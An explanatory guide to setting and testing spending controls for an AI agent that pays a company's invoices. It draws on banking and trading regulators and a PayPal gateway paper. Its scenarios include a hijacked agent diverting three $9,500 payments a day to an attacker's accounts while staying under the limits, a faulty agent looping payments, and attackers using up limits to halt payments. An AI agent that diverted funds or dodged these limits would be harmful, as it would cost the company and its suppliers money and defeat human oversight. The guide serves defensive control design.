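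Suppose the records cover 240 working days. Payments totaled about $20,000 on each of 228 days and $75,000 on each of the 12 month-end days. A daily limit of $50,000 would leave plenty of room on ordinary days but block part of every month-end run.

Past payments can also include mistakes. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, warns that monitoring based only on an account's history can mislead. Its example is a check-cashing business that has always deposited large sums of cash, although such businesses normally withdraw cash to pay customers. Similarly, a company that sets limits from last year's totals should first remove known duplicate payments.

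### A loop that pays every second

Suppose a fault makes the agent send the same $2,000 payment every second, on a day when it has paid nothing else. The table shows what happens in the first hour under each control alone.

| Control | Payments sent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | $7,200,000 |
| Daily limit of $50,000 | 25 | $50,000 |
| Velocity cap of 20 payments an hour | 20 | $40,000 |
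| Circuit breaker that opens at the third identical request | 2 | $4,000 |

The breaker works best, but only if it recognises the requests as identical. If the agent invents a new invoice number each time, only the cap and the daily limit restrict it. It then sends $40,000 in the first 20 seconds and can't send the last $10,000 until an hour later. The cap therefore saves at most $10,000, but it gives staff an hour to respond to an alert.

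The cap does more against small payments, because it holds a loop of $20 payments to $400 an hour.

A cap of 20 payments an hour lets the agent send an ordinary day's 12 payments at once. A company that pays its suppliers in a single weekly run would need to send about 60 at once. The cap should therefore be based on the busiest hour of legitimate payments rather than the daily average.

### Three extra payments a day

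In an earlier example, an agent could divert $28,500 a day on top of its ordinary payments and stay under the daily limit. If a hijacked agent sent that sum each day as three payments of $9,500 to accounts an attacker controls, the attacker would receive $570,000 over 20 working days.

A monthly limit of $500,000 is $100,000 above the ordinary $400,000, but the attacker can take much more than $100,000 because the limit does not reserve $400,000 for genuine invoices. After ten days the agent has paid out $485,000, including $285,000 to the attacker. On the eleventh day the limit starts to block genuine payments too, and most suppliers then wait until the next month to be paid.

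The company can hold the loss below $100,000 with a limit that grows during the month. On working day d, the agent may have paid out at most:

$100,000 + $20,000 × d

On the fourth day this limit is $180,000. By then the agent has made $80,000 of ordinary payments and sent the attacker $85,500 over the first three days. One more payment of $9,500 brings the total to $175,000, and the software blocks the next one, after the attacker has received $95,000. Staff must then stop the agent, because further payments to the attacker could use up the room under the limit meant for genuine invoices.

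A separate total for each supplier may catch the diversion sooner. If the company applies its approval threshold to each supplier's daily total, a second $9,500 payment to the same supplier needs a person's approval. An attacker could avoid this by sending one payment a day to each of three accounts. The FFIEC describes a similar gap in banks' daily monitoring of cash. Banks can use a report to find small transactions that add up to a large sum, such as $3,000 transactions that total $30,000 over 15 days.

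If the invoice company required approval to pay any supplier more than $30,000 in any 15 days, each of the three accounts could receive three payments before the fourth was held. The attacker would get $85,500 with all three accounts, or $28,500 with one. Some regular suppliers would need a higher limit. FFIEC's example doesn't show how many genuine payments such a limit would delay, because it concerns reports that staff investigate.

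### An honest month-end

On the last working day of the month, the agent has 30 genuine invoices of $2,500 each, $75,000 in all. It pays 20 of them, which reaches both the hourly cap and the daily limit, and the other ten wait. If the limit resets at midnight, the agent can pay the remaining $25,000 on the next working day, along with that day's usual $20,000.

The delay may cost nothing if the software pays invoices in order of their due dates and the last ten aren't due yet. If the delay makes them late, suppliers can charge for it. In the UK, a business can charge another business interest of 8 percent plus the Bank of England base rate on a late invoice, as well as a fixed sum, according to the Small Business Commissioner. Law Donut, a legal information site for small firms, lists the fixed sum as £40 for a debt under £1,000, £70 for a debt from £1,000 up to £10,000, and £100 for a debt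 of £10,000 or more.

Suppose the base rate is 4 percent and the ten invoices are for £2,500 each. Interest on all ten comes to about £8 for one day or £58 for a week, but the fixed sums come to £700. Almost all the cost comes from missing the due date, so reviewing blocked payments on the same day saves far more than reviewing them quickly the next morning. The fixed sums also make it cheaper to hold back one large invoice than several small ones. A single late invoice for £25,000 would add a fixed sum of £100 rather than £700.

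### Planned exceptions

The company could avoid these delays by permanently raising the daily limit to $80,000, but a fault could then cost it an extra $30,000 on any day of the year. Suppose each month-end stop costs $200 in staff time and late charges, or $2,400 a year, and the company expects q faults a year that use up the whole limit. The higher limit adds $30,000 × q to its expected annual losses, so it saves money only if q is below 0.08, or fewer than one such fault about every 12 years.

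A planned exception raises the limit only on the 12 month-end days. If faults are equally likely on all 240 working days, the extra expected loss falls to $1,500 × q. The exception then pays for itself unless the company expects more than 1.6 such faults a year, in which case it should not let the agent pay invoices at all. This calculation overstates the benefit of the exception if faults are more common on busy days, or if arranging the exception takes a lot of time.

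It is safer for a manager to approve the 30 invoices than to approve an extra $30,000 of spending. The software can then allow payments above the normal limit only if they match those payees and amounts, so an agent stuck in a loop that day cannot use the extra allowance. The hourly cap needs no exception, because the agent can spread the 30 payments over two hours.

### Staff who raise the limit on request

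Exceptions become dangerous when staff grant them mainly to get payments moving. In October 2012, a trader at the broker Rochdale Securities sent Morgan Stanley a steady series of orders for Apple shares, totaling about $525 million by the end of the day. Rochdale's daily limit was $200 million. According to the SEC (2014), Morgan Stanley's trading desk raised the limit without adequate checks, first to $500 million and then to $750 million, so that the orders could go through.

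The trader was committing fraud. He had changed a customer's order from 1,625 shares to 1,625,000, planning to keep the profit if the price rose and call the order a mistake if it fell. The price fell, and Rochdale lost $5.3 million and later closed. Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Its limit had caught the right orders, but its written procedures lacked reasonable guidance for the desk on when to raise the limit.

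A copy of the original customer's order would have revealed the fraud. When the invoice agent reaches its limit, whoever decides whether to raise it should likewise look at the invoices and delivery records rather than rely on the agent's explanation.

Brokers still have trouble with temporary limit increases. The *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, criticises firms that change limits during the day without requiring approval or recording a reason, or that fail to ensure that temporary increases end. It recommends testing any software that is supposed to restore the old limit. It also recommends that when staff release an order from a soft block, someone else review their reasons.

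Software can enforce some of these rules. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes the gateway through which PayPal's staff and applications send requests to language models. The gateway governs computing costs, not payments, but managers there also ask for higher limits. Nobody may approve their own request, and a central administrator can set a maximum that no department's limit may exceed. The system can also tie an approval to the exact change the reviewer saw, so it would detect an edit that raised a $60,000 request to $600,000 after the review.

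PayPal's gateway also requires each cap to be higher than the one for the next shorter period. This is slightly stricter than Circle's rule, which allows equal limits. The stricter rule can catch typing errors. If someone at the invoice company added a zero to the $50,000 daily limit, the new limit would equal the $500,000 monthly limit, and the software would reject the change.

### Using up a limit to halt payments

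Some attackers may want the agent to reach its limit. Twenty payments of $1 would use up the hourly cap for only $20, and the agent could then pay nobody for the rest of the hour. Five requests for $9,500 each would reserve $47,500 of the daily limit, even if the payments never went through. If staff responded by raising the limit, the attacker could also use the higher limit to steal money.

The software should check the supplier and the invoice before it counts or reserves anything, so that false requests do not use up the limits. It can also limit each supplier to five of the 20 payments allowed in an hour. A supplier that sends many tiny genuine invoices would then delay only its own payments.

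Essential payments need their own allowance. The company could reserve $10,000 of the $50,000 for wages, tax and rent, along with a few of the 20 hourly payments, and restrict both to a fixed list of payees. That would leave $40,000 for everything else, so some legitimate payments would reach the limit sooner. PayPal's gateway similarly separates budgets by family of models, so someone who has used up one budget can still work with other models.

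### Observing a limit before enforcing it

PayPal introduces new limits in what it calls shadow mode, in which the software records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Administrators can also test a draft rule against spending so far in the current day, week or month. The test is useful because a new rule counts money already spent in that period. If the invoice company switched on its $50,000 limit on the afternoon of a month-end day, after the agent had paid $60,000, the next payment would fail.

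Observing without blocking is riskier for payments than for computing costs, because the loop in the first scenario could send $7.2 million in an hour while the software only recorded it. The company can enforce a looser limit of $100,000 a day while it records what the $50,000 limit would have blocked. The trial should include a month-end, because a trial from the 2nd to the 20th might record no false stops and make the company too confident in the lower limit.

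A warning at 90 percent of the monthly limit, the gateway's typical setting, would come too late. In the second scenario, the agent would pass $450,000 on the tenth day, after at least $256,500 had gone to the attacker. The warning would also go off on the last day of a month without fraud, when the total reaches $455,000. A better warning would compare the total with the expected $20,000 a day and alert staff when it was $60,000 ahead. The diversion would trigger this warning on the third day, but month-end payments without fraud would not, because they put the total only $55,000 ahead.

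PayPal's spending rules are on by default because a cap that someone forgot to enable "silently does nothing", which the paper describes as the worse failure for cost control. A separate switch determines whether the rules can block requests or only observe them. If someone at the invoice company left such a switch in observation mode after the trial, every limit would be disabled at once, so the software should alert a manager.

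A gateway rule can pause a user's access for a fixed number of hours, but only once in each period. This would suit payments badly, because an agent in a payment loop would resume after the pause and the same rule would not stop it again in that period.

More than 12,000 developers use PayPal's gateway, which is good evidence that a large company can operate such rules. The paper gives no figures for how much overspending the rules prevented or how much useful work they blocked. According to the paper, thresholds need continual adjustment to match actual use.

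### Writing down the reasons for a limit

Financial regulators expect firms to be able to justify their thresholds. FINRA criticises brokers that set limits without considering their type of business, or that keep no documents showing the limits are reasonable. For bank monitoring systems, FFIEC expects managers to explain why each threshold suits the bank's risks. It also expects senior staff or the compliance officer to approve most changes, and someone independent to check that the system works.

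The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but some had not clearly recorded who was responsible for those controls. The best firms adjusted their controls to the type of algorithm and what it traded. By the same reasoning, an agent that pays a few large building contractors needs different limits from one that pays hundreds of small suppliers.

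None of this guidance applies to an ordinary company just because its agent pays invoices, but the company can follow it with little effort. When it sets a daily limit, it might record that payments on ordinary days total about $20,000, that month-ends need an exception, and that the head of accounts owns the limit and will review it monthly. A successor who wants to raise the limit can then check whether those facts have changed.

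### Tests before launch

The company can run most of its tests against a simulated bank. The duplicate check should be off for the first test, or it may stop the second payment before the breaker has anything to count.

| Control | Setting | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Opens at the third identical request | Request the same payment ten times | Two payments go out |
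| Velocity cap | 20 payments an hour | Send 21 different payments of $1 to several suppliers | The last one waits |
| Daily limit | $50,000 | Replay a month-end run without an exception | $25,000 waits |
| Growing monthly limit | $100,000 plus $20,000 for each working day | Add three payments of $9,500 a day to three suppliers | The software blocks a payment on the fourth day |
| Supplier limit | $30,000 in 15 days | Send one supplier $9,500 a day | The fourth payment needs approval |
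| Planned exception | 30 listed invoices on one day | Request an unlisted invoice once the normal limit is used up | The software refuses it, and the exception is gone the next day |
| Essential payments | $10,000 set aside | Use up the other $40,000, then request the rent | The rent goes out |

The company should run each test with only the control being tested, and then again with all of them. The supplier limit, for example, would hold payments in the fourth test on the same day as the growing monthly limit, which could hide a fault in either one. The company should also replay a full year of past payments with every control on and count the genuine ones that fail.

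The FCA found that some trading firms tested their algorithms on past periods of market stress and added new periods as they occurred. The invoice company can add each new kind of peak or fault to its tests in the same way. The trading firms then made small pilot trades in the real market and examined them closely. The company could run a similar pilot by giving the agent a daily limit of $2,000 for the first week and having a person compare every payment with its invoice.

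### Figures to review each month

The first figure is the number of genuine payments that the limits blocked. In the month-end example, the daily limit delays ten of the month's 258 genuine payments (3.9 percent), worth $25,000 of the $455,000 total (5.5 percent). The company should also record how many of the delayed payments missed their due dates, since those are the ones that cost money. If the same peak causes the delays each month, a planned exception is better than a higher limit.

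The company should count overrides separately, including both payments that staff released and limits that they raised. The record should show who made each decision, why, and whether any temporary increase ended on time. If staff approved all of the last 20 requests, the limit may be too low, or they may be approving requests without reading them. The company can check whether staff read them by adding a fake invoice to the next batch and blocking its payment in case someone approves it.

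The time to stop runs from the first wrong payment to the last. Real faults should be rare, so the company will usually have to measure this time in a drill. At one $2,000 payment a second, a 14-minute delay like Citigroup's would cost $1.68 million without automatic limits. With the breaker working, the loop costs $4,000 however long staff take to respond. Losses from slow diversions depend much more on people noticing them, and each working day that the three extra payments go unnoticed costs another $28,500. A drill for slow diversions should mix false invoices into the agent's ordinary work and measure how many days pass before anyone asks about them.
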